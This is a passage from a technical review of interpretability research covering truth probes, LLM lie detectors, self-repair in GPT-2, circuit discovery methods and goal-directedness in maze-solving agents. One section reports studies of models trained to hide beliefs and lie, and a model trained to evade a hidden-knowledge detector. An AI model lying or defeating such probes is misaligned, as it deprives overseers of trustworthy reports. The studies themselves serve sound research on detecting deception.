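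where g is a general truth direction and s is one that flips with negation. On plain statements the two always appear together, so the probe learns roughly g + s. If g and s are at right angles, its score on any statement is

τ · (|g|² + p·|s|²)

For negated statements this becomes τ · (|g|² − |s|²), which has the wrong sign whenever s is longer than g.

The measurements fit this picture. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, they explained about 33% each. In later layers the general direction dominated, and probes trained on plain statements began to work well on negated ones. An earlier study had examined only layer 12 and proposed that language models represent truth in two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 is partway through the model's shift from the direction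 that flips with negation to the general one.

Transfer between tasks was less consistent. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" reached an AUROC of 0.82 on such statements. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which the model can check as two separate facts, reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. For equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", truth became readable at much later layers than for simple facts. But a probe trained on those equations at layer 25 scored 0.96 on factual statements, which is hard to explain if the model represents truth entirely separately for arithmetic and geography.

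Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it nearly perpendicular to the one found without a question. Directions found with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. One possible reason is that, after a question, the probe picks up the yes-or-no answer the model is about to output.

Bao and colleagues attributed the inconsistency to the model's capability. They trained probes on plain statements in six topics and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with its instruction-tuned version. They thought Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for a weakness of the models.

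That conclusion may depend on the choice of layer, because Bao and colleagues probed each model at only one. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. By the formula above, transfer to negated statements should then be close to chance. Some of the weaker models may therefore have a consistent truth direction a few layers later. Capability could still matter, for example if stronger models complete the change at an earlier layer, but finding out would require testing every layer in every model.

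### Telling a divided representation from a narrow probe

When a probe works on one task and fails on another, the model may represent the property in two ways, or the probe may have learned a shortcut. In plain statements about cities, "true" and "belongs together" always coincide, so a probe trained only on these statements could learn either one. Adding negated statements separates the two, because only the general direction g classifies both plain and negated statements correctly. The reversal in the early layers therefore shows that the probe's training data were too narrow for those layers, and is poor evidence that the model represents facts about Paris in two conflicting ways.

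We can often detect this kind of dependence by leaving datasets out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does so for classifiers that read a model's sparse autoencoder features to spot malicious prompts. For each feature j it computes

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature for email formatting has a weight of 2, which drops to 0.1 without one collection of emails. Then r_j is at most 0.05, and the feature was mostly helping the classifier recognise that collection.

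Truth probes usually transfer better when trained on broader data. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single task transferred badly, and training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Simple statements can be enough if they are varied. Bao and colleagues trained probes on short statements, both plain and negated, and tested them on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, where they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, keeping only the answers that a probe classified as true raised accuracy from 55% to 64% and discarded about a fifth of the answers.

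However, a broad probe can make a divided representation look unified. If a model represents truth along one direction for geography and another for arithmetic, a probe trained on both can add the two directions. It will do well on both tasks even though the model has no shared truth direction. A stronger test is to evaluate the probe on a task that was not in its training data. An even stronger test is to change activations along the direction found for one task and check whether the model's answers on another task change.

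The counting results are more likely than the negation results to reflect real fragmentation. Truth was readable in the five-city lists, but not along the direction found with the two-city lists. But longer lists also make longer sentences, which could shift the activations for unrelated reasons, and nobody has intervened on either direction to see whether the model uses it. Where even a probe trained on the task does badly, as with equations that have three operations, the model may not have worked out the answer, in which case there is no representation of truth to fragment.

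### Whether a truth probe measures belief

A direction that marked true statements in every task might still not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if language models have beliefs, the methods they examined are unlikely to find them, for both conceptual and practical reasons. Bao and colleagues similarly think their own probes probably capture an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. "Paris is in France," for example, is both true and widely accepted. Probes for goals and preferences face a similar problem, and there is less agreement about the right labels for them.

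Belief probes are useful when a model gives a false answer despite having learned the true one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a working definition of a model's default belief: the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The study checks consistency by asking each question five times. If the model contradicts its default answer while playing a character, the contradiction counts as a lie, and a good probe should still recover the default answer. This makes belief measurable, but it defines belief by behaviour in one setting.

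Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used harder cases by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and contradict them in their answers. Cooney verified these beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When prompts led ordinary models to lie, four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models, across 31 models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

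A model can also learn to defeat a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's readout of hidden knowledge, and recommends using the readout only alongside other checks.

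## Backup components and multiple circuits for one task

Researchers can't reliably infer how fragmented a network is, or how many mechanisms it has for a task, by counting the circuits they find, whether they find one small circuit or several. When they remove one component, the remaining components can change what they do, and the usual tests of a circuit can't distinguish a single mechanism from a mixture.

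### How GPT-2 picks the other name

Much of the evidence comes from sentences like those Dahiya and Blondin used to study how copying develops. A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name. On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a form of activation patching that changes only chosen paths between components, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that information to keep later heads from attending to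 "John". Three name mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A person could do the same by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one left.

The circuit also has parts that aren't necessary for this procedure. They include the copy-suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10, which lower the score of "Mary" here as they did that of "Google" in the iPhone experiments. More surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads began to copy "Mary" in their place. The researchers called these backup name mover heads because they do little of this copying on ordinary IOI prompts.

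Backups make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues used a demanding test, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M and compares the results:

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

Here m is the average logit difference between the two names. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the gap in m between the circuit and the full model should be close to zero for every choice of K. A circuit without the backup heads would fail when K is the set of name movers, because the full model has replacements for them and the circuit doesn't. Even with the backups included, the circuit failed the hardest versions of the test.

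### Why ablation understates a component's importance

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, ablated the attention heads of one layer at a time by substituting activations from other prompts, and measured how the direct contribution of every later layer changed. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this effect, more generally called self-repair, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

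Late MLP layers also helped restore the answer. They normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLP layers. Much of the self-repair therefore came from reduced suppression and didn't require a backup component.

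An invented IOI example shows how this affects an experiment. A main head adds 3 to Mary's lead over John. A backup head adds 1.5, but only when the main head isn't working. A suppressor cancels a third of what the two heads add, and the rest of the model adds 0.5.

| Ablated | Main head | Backup | Suppressor | Rest | Mary's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Main head | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
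| Backup | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The main head contributes 3 directly to the lead, but ablating it lowers the lead by only 1. Ablating the backup head alone changes nothing. Ablating both heads lowers the lead by 2, twice the sum of the separate effects.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as

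self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In their example, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, so later parts of the model have made up 0.3. Applied to Mary's lead in the table, the formula gives −1 − (−3) = 2. The backup supplies 1.5 of this and the weaker suppressor 0.5.

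Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in models from several families, using ordinary text instead of one task. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens. It was almost absent on some tokens, while on others the model overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of it needs no change in any other component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a scale S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head that points the same way as the rest shortens the vector, and dividing by a smaller number then amplifies everything that remains. If S′ is the scale after the ablation, and nothing else responds,

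Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scale shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat it as a rough guide. Zero ablation tends to disturb the scale most.

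It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla also compensates for damage and DeepMind trained it without dropout. Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft answer and many layers correct its remaining errors. A backup head would then be one that can copy names but usually doesn't because other heads have already done so.

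There is some evidence that multiple heads in GPT-2 can do the same task, even on prompts where only some of them do it. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also started copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, some heads with more basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

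Circuit searches can still find the most important components despite self-repair, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head that loses half its measured effect will often still be identified. Rushing and Nanda expect most mistakes to involve borderline components, particularly when some are repaired much more than others.

### How automated circuit discovery works

Wang and colleagues found their circuit through many hand-designed experiments. Later methods automate the search and usually look for edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one component's contribution from a single later component's input and leave every other edge in place. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges when the inputs that control where a head attends and what information it moves are counted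 separately.

Patching every edge on every prompt would be slow, so a popular method, edge attribution patching, estimates the results. For edge e and prompt x, the score is

s(e, x) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where a is the vector that the edge carries on the prompt, a′ is the vector it carries on an altered prompt, such as one with different names, and m is the logit difference. This is the gradient's prediction of what patching the edge would do. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the scores for all edges at once. A refinement uses integrated gradients, which cope better when the output has levelled off.

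The method then averages each edge's score over all the prompts, keeps the edges with the highest averages, and checks on new prompts whether this circuit is faithful. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that averaging assumes the model uses the same computation for every prompt, which the researcher may want to test, and that the procedure can return only one circuit.

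Suppose a model uses one mechanism on half the prompts and another on the rest. An edge that scores 1 on the first half and 0 on the second averages 0.5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt. The top edges of both mechanisms therefore end up in the same circuit. Averaging can also hide competition, as it did for the Pythia-6.9B head that favoured false locations but true languages.

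### One faithful circuit for two tasks

To see whether this happens in practice, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition with single-token numbers and entity binding. In entity binding, the model gets a prompt describing which object is in which box and has to complete a sentence like "Box D contains the". They ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges each time.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
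|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. This is because nearly all its edges appear in the separate circuits: 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two circuits, but the faithfulness scores did not show this. Results were similar for other pairs of tasks, two other models and other ways of scoring edges.

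This matters most when researchers don't know they have mixed anything. Llama3-8B, for example, appears to do arithmetic using many heuristics, each of which applies to only some sums. A single circuit for addition could be highly faithful and still consist of many such heuristics.

Rai and colleagues therefore looked for mixtures within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, difficulty or kind of words but keeping the rule for the right answer. For example, an IOI prompt might have three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was at least as faithful on the new variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

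| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of the entity-binding failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first object on a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth object.

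The 86 one-way transfers are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the seven pairs that failed in both directions. In one example from Llama, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two failed on three. We would expect this if the model extends one mechanism for harder prompts, since adding three numbers plausibly involves everything that adding two does and something more. One-way pairs also shared about as many edges as pairs that transferred both ways, with a median overlap of 55% against 54%. The median for the seven pairs that failed in both directions was lower, at 45%. None of those seven involved addition or repeated sequences, so changing the surface of a prompt doesn't always change the mechanism.

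### Grouping the prompts before searching

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups and then finding a circuit for each group. Their method represents each prompt by its own edge scores, before any averaging. It marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, compresses the resulting list of up to a million yes-or-no entries to 20 numbers, and groups prompts whose numbers are similar. The method does not use task labels.

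The method was given a mix of indirect object identification (IOI) and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2, and it formed seven groups, each containing only one of the tasks. The circuits for the IOI groups had a faithfulness near zero on almost all of the sequence prompts, and vice versa. When the researchers split the same prompts at random, every resulting circuit worked on both tasks.

Within a task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, the method put at least 87% of prompts into groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. This doesn't show that the method sorted prompts by mechanism, because differently worded prompts could produce different edge scores even if the important steps were the same. A better test is whether the groups' circuits work on different prompts. They clearly did for four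 of the seven pairs and weakly did for a fifth, but random splits also produced circuits that worked on different prompts for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splitting.

The method also requires researchers to choose the number of groups. The automatic criterion created too many when the researchers applied it within a task, so they set the number to match the variants they had written. An investigator with an unfamiliar dataset would not know that number. A group also need not correspond to a mechanism. Of the seven groups found for two tasks, two consisted of IOI prompts with letters in place of names, but only one of these had a circuit that worked best on such prompts. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses for further experiments, which seems right. Any errors in the edge scores also affect the groups.

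### Two sub-networks with few edges in common

Rai and colleagues showed that one circuit can contain several mechanisms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead looked for several circuits that do the same task on the same prompts.

They built on DiscoGP, a search method from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. It gives every edge e an adjustable number l_e, which determines how likely the search is to keep that edge, and tunes all of these numbers by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues minimise

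L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap

The fidelity term rewards a sub-network for giving the right answer by itself, and the sparsity term penalises it for having many edges. The completeness term penalises it if the rest of the network can still do the task. The λ's set how much each penalty counts. The overlap term is the new one:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges of a sub-network found earlier

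E is the set of all edges, and σ(l_e) is close to 1 for an edge that the search is likely to keep. Reusing old edges is therefore penalized, so the search tends to take a different route if one exists.

The researchers report two sub-networks for IOI in GPT-2 small, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each chooses the right name on 100% of test prompts when all other edges carry zeros. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either sub-network. On eight other sets of prompts, about grammar and Python code, pairs of accurate sub-networks shared between 5% and 11% of their edges. When the researchers repeated the IOI search 20 times with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every result.

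A and B share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected from two random selections of these sizes, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their edges. The search evidently has some tendency to return to the same edges, but it can find a circuit without most of them.

The components overlap much more than the edges do. Each sub-network includes about 70% of the model's components, and about 80% of those in A are also in B, so A and B connect many of the same components in different ways. Every layer adds to one shared stream, so information can often travel from one component to another either directly or through other components. Two sets of edges may therefore carry much the same information by different routes.

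### Whether the search builds what the model never uses

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are present and active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But perfect accuracy in isolation shows only that a sub-network can do the task by itself. Further evidence would be needed to show that the model uses it in normal operation.

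The search sets more than 96% of edges to zero, so most components receive inputs unlike any they would get from text. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components may depend on the average value of their inputs, and because it gave noisy results. Yu and colleagues defend it as the strictest test, since any other replacement value may contain traces of the information the researcher is trying to remove. Zeros do prevent such leaks, but a search over 32,500 edges may find a combination that gives the right answer only because the other edges are set to zero.

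One of Chen and colleagues' own results looks like a case of this. They narrowed down the edges that many IOI sub-networks shared to three, which by themselves choose the right name 86.7% of the time. These edges connect the input to the first MLP layer, that layer to attention head L10H7, and L10H7 to the output. L10H7 seems an odd part of a mechanism that produces "Mary", because in the full model it lowers the score of the name it attends to, and on IOI prompts it reduces Mary's lead.

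The chain probably works by counting names. Nothing reaches the inputs that determine where L10H7 attends, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. It would then lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" falls more and "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, the chain solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use, since the same head attends selectively there.

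The tests on the full model are also hard to interpret. Removing any one of the three edges left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which Chen and colleagues take to show that no single edge is indispensable. Removing two or more lowered it to about 31%. But the edges form a chain, and removing one already breaks it, so the model can evidently do the task without this chain. The drop after removing a second edge must have another cause, perhaps disturbance to components outside the chain.

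Zero ablation doesn't explain all of the variety. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, a search method that fills the removed edges with activations from other prompts or with averages. When the search targeted only the right answer, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. The figure rose to 34% when the circuit also had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Another method, ACDC, removes unimportant edges one by one, and its results changed when the researchers altered the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads within a layer.

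The Edge Pruning result suggests that much of the variety in circuits arises because the test is easy to pass. It only requires choosing between two names, and many partial computations will choose correctly. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the greater agreement to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with IOI. That may be part of the explanation, but a circuit that also reproduces the model's confidence and its other candidates is a better guide to how this model arrives at "Mary" than one that only picks the same name.

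IOI also turned out to be a mixture. When the researchers banned all three edges of the chain, DiscoGP could no longer find a sub-network with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded when they searched separately on prompts that mention the right person first and prompts that mention them second. As in Rai and colleagues' experiments, how the task was defined affected how many mechanisms there seemed to be.

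The researchers also offer a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should be common. There are so many ways to choose a few hundred edges that, by the pigeonhole principle, some very different choices must have nearly the same total effect on the logits. The argument assumes that the effects of edges simply add up. It also shows only that two choices resemble each other, and their resemblance to the full model is a separate assumption. The guarantee weakens quickly on larger test sets because the number of distinguishable effects grows exponentially with the number of prompts.

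### Why the network fails without A

Deleting either A or B leaves the model slightly worse than guessing at choosing the right name. If the two were independent mechanisms, the model should be able to lose one and rely on the other. Without A, it is right only 46.2% of the time, even though B loses only the 96 edges it shares with A and about 93% of B remains. Without B, it is right 45.8% of the time.

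The missing 96 edges may be enough to disable B. Most of them are in the early layers, where a single edge can supply information to much of the later computation. If they include the three-edge chain, its absence alone might explain the failure, since removing it from the IOI sub-networks the researchers found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. A and B would then share a first stage that both need, even though most of their edges differ, and calling them separate mechanisms would be misleading.

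Another possibility is that the rest of the network interferes. B gets a perfect score when every other edge carries zeros, but deleting A leaves about 30,000 other edges active, and some of them may oppose the right answer. To simplify, ignore the shared edges and suppose A adds 3 to Mary's lead, B adds 2 and everything else subtracts 2.2. Mary's lead is 2.8 in the full model and 2 with B alone. Without A, B still adds 2, but the lead falls to −0.2 and the model answers "John". The 31% accuracy after removing the chain suggests that such opposition exists. A network with no information about the answer would score around 50%, so a much lower score means that something is favouring the repeated name.

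Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. The first is to run B in isolation without the shared edges. If B still solves the task, the loss of those edges is not what disables it. The second is to return the 96 edges to the network without A. If accuracy stays low, either B can't overcome the opposition or the other edges disrupt its inputs.

The search itself also pushes the score towards 50%. DiscoGP's completeness term is lowest when the rest of the network gives every candidate answer the same probability, which for two names means 50% each. A search can achieve this by including all the important edges in A, or by including edges whose removal upsets the balance among the others. Yu and colleagues designed the term to make circuits complete, and a low score without A shows that the model depends on A's edges. But because the search optimized for this outcome, the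 score is poor evidence that A contains everything the model uses.

### Whether a mechanistic explanation can be unique

In a large model, a search can only sample the possible circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They asked whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation are met by only one explanation. This question is adapted from statistics, where a model is identifiable if its parameters can be uniquely determined with enough data.

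In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each possible sub-network by itself and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

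One neuron can have several descriptions. Suppose its activation is the sum of its two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. The network passes the number itself to the next layer without applying a cut-off, so we can't tell from its behaviour which description is right.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose states matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when they intervened on those states. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways in all to map them to parts of the network. Methods that start with an algorithm can therefore be ambiguous too.

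As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. These totals exaggerate the number of separate mechanisms, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a working circuit produces another working circuit, which is counted separately. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which may constrain them similarly, but they are also far larger, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

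Méloux and colleagues consider whether any of this is a problem. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. An explanation of a neural network might likewise be good enough if it lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. They mention a dispute in which critics warned that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways. One reply was that the resulting explanations still let us predict and control what the model does.

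That reply may satisfy an engineer who wants to change the model's answer, but it doesn't help with the question of fragmentation, because a dormant pathway that researchers can switch on doesn't produce the model's ordinary answers. To count the mechanisms that do, an explanation has to account for what the components do in the intact model, including the components it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving towards requiring researchers to justify every omission by its causal effect. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would settle the matter, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

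## Whether a model's actions and errors point to one goal

Counting a network's circuits can't show whether it pursues one goal, because a single goal could guide many mechanisms, and a network with one compact mechanism might have no goal. Researchers have therefore also studied which targets models head for, what kinds of mistakes they make, and how their actions change when someone alters an internal representation of a target.

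### One objective or many triggered tendencies

One view is that training can produce a network that represents an objective and picks the actions that would best achieve it. Alignment researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, because it does its own optimising inside the process that trained it. Shard theory, a rival view that Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, holds that training produces many tendencies, or shards, and that each becomes active in situations like those where it earned reward.

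In one of Turner's examples, a robot has a rule to grab any trash that appears near the centre of its view. The robot might tidy a room without representing a tidy room anywhere. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models similarly, as collections of patterns that gain or lose influence during training. A pattern's influence is how differently the model would act without it, which ablation is also meant to measure.

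These views predict different results when researchers intervene. If one represented objective guides the network, altering it should redirect the network's actions everywhere, including in unfamiliar situations. If separate tendencies guide the network, altering one should affect its actions only where that tendency is active and leave the other tendencies unchanged.

Behaviour alone is often poor evidence of whether a model has one goal or several. An agent in a maze might value cheese at 10 points and the top-right corner at 6, and lose a point for every step. If the cheese is 3 steps away and the corner is 5, the agent goes for the cheese, which is worth 7 points against 1. If the cheese is 12 steps away, it is worth −2, so the agent goes to the corner. The agent would appear to switch between two goals depending on the maze, although it consistently applies a single objective. If it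 instead had two separate tendencies that produced the same choices, a utility function fitted to those choices would describe it equally well.

### A network that seeks cheese or a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of a real network that behaves this way. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes a picture of a maze as input and outputs a probability for each move. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. In a few mazes it reaches neither.

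Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". Three distances predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy on held-out mazes: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors. The network's choice depends partly on the maze, but these distances leave much of it unexplained.

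The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The imaginary agent with the points system would ignore that the cheese is two squares away if a wall makes the walk twenty steps long. The real network apparently tends to go toward cheese that is close in a straight line, which fits a triggered tendency better than a careful weighing of costs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a network that weighed costs but estimated them badly might also use straight-line distance. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen other networks, each trained with the cheese in a different region.

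The researchers looked for the network's representation of the cheese in a layer about halfway through. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye while moving the cheese and found 11 in which a patch of high activation moved with it.

They tested these channels with a form of activation patching, replacing the 11 channels' activations in one maze with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should affect the network's choice of move only when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, but also something else that affects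 the choice.

The researchers could also move the target by hand. In channel 55, they set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5, and the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they scored the direct route to each square by

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the network gives to the n moves along the route. A route with move probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, scores 0.71. Taking the nth root allows a fair comparison between long and short routes. In small mazes with no real cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all possible target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

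Both edits worked less well than placing real cheese on the target square, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. The edits also worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the pull towards the corner remained and competed with the edited location. If the network had only one target, stored in one place, it should have followed an edit to any square.

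Mini and colleagues did not find a matching representation of the corner, and there may not be one. The corner never moves, so a general tendency to go up and right would be enough. In that case, researchers can read and edit the network's representation of one "goal", the cheese, while the other is closer to a habit. The 11 channels are also weak evidence of many goals, because they redundantly track the same cheese, and the competition is between the cheese and the corner.

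### The map and plan of a language-model agent

Language models can also act as agents that move through an environment step by step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received a text map showing the walls, its own position and a goal square. At each step, it reasoned in writing, chose one move and then received the updated map.

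The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so it was not relying on a crude preference such as "go right". When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The agent also tended to move towards keys, even useless ones. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves on these grids, but 75% of them were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt conflicts with an association from training, since keys usually help players progress in games. Shard theory would lead us to expect a tendency like this, which an object triggers whether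 or not it helps with the task. However, the agent nearly always reached the goal when the key was useless and there was only one route, so the tendency was much weaker than the maze network's tendency to head for the corner.

To see what the agent represents, the researchers trained probes on its residual stream at the last few tokens before it starts to reason. Each probe took the activations and one square's coordinates and classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produces a decoded map. A small neural network probe labelled roughly 70% of squares correctly, and up to 76% on 11-by-11 grids. It found the goal and the agent reliably but imprecisely, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for their positions were less than two steps off on average, but it was much worse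 at locating walls.

A linear probe scored only 39% on the 11-by-11 grids, and the paper concludes that the model probably encodes the map nonlinearly. This result can't support that conclusion. A linear probe adds a score from the activations to a score from a square's coordinates, so the activations contribute the same amount to the "goal" score of every square in a grid. The probe therefore can't test whether a particular square matches the location in the activations, even if the model stores the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible form. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's row and column directly from the activations.

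The researchers then checked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on its own blurry map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on this decoded map. This is some evidence that the agent was heading for the goal but had misjudged where things were. But there are only four possible moves, and on an open grid two of them are often equally good, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on almost any other map. The agreement rose further when the researchers accepted moves that suited any of several likely positions, but counting more moves as correct was bound to raise it.

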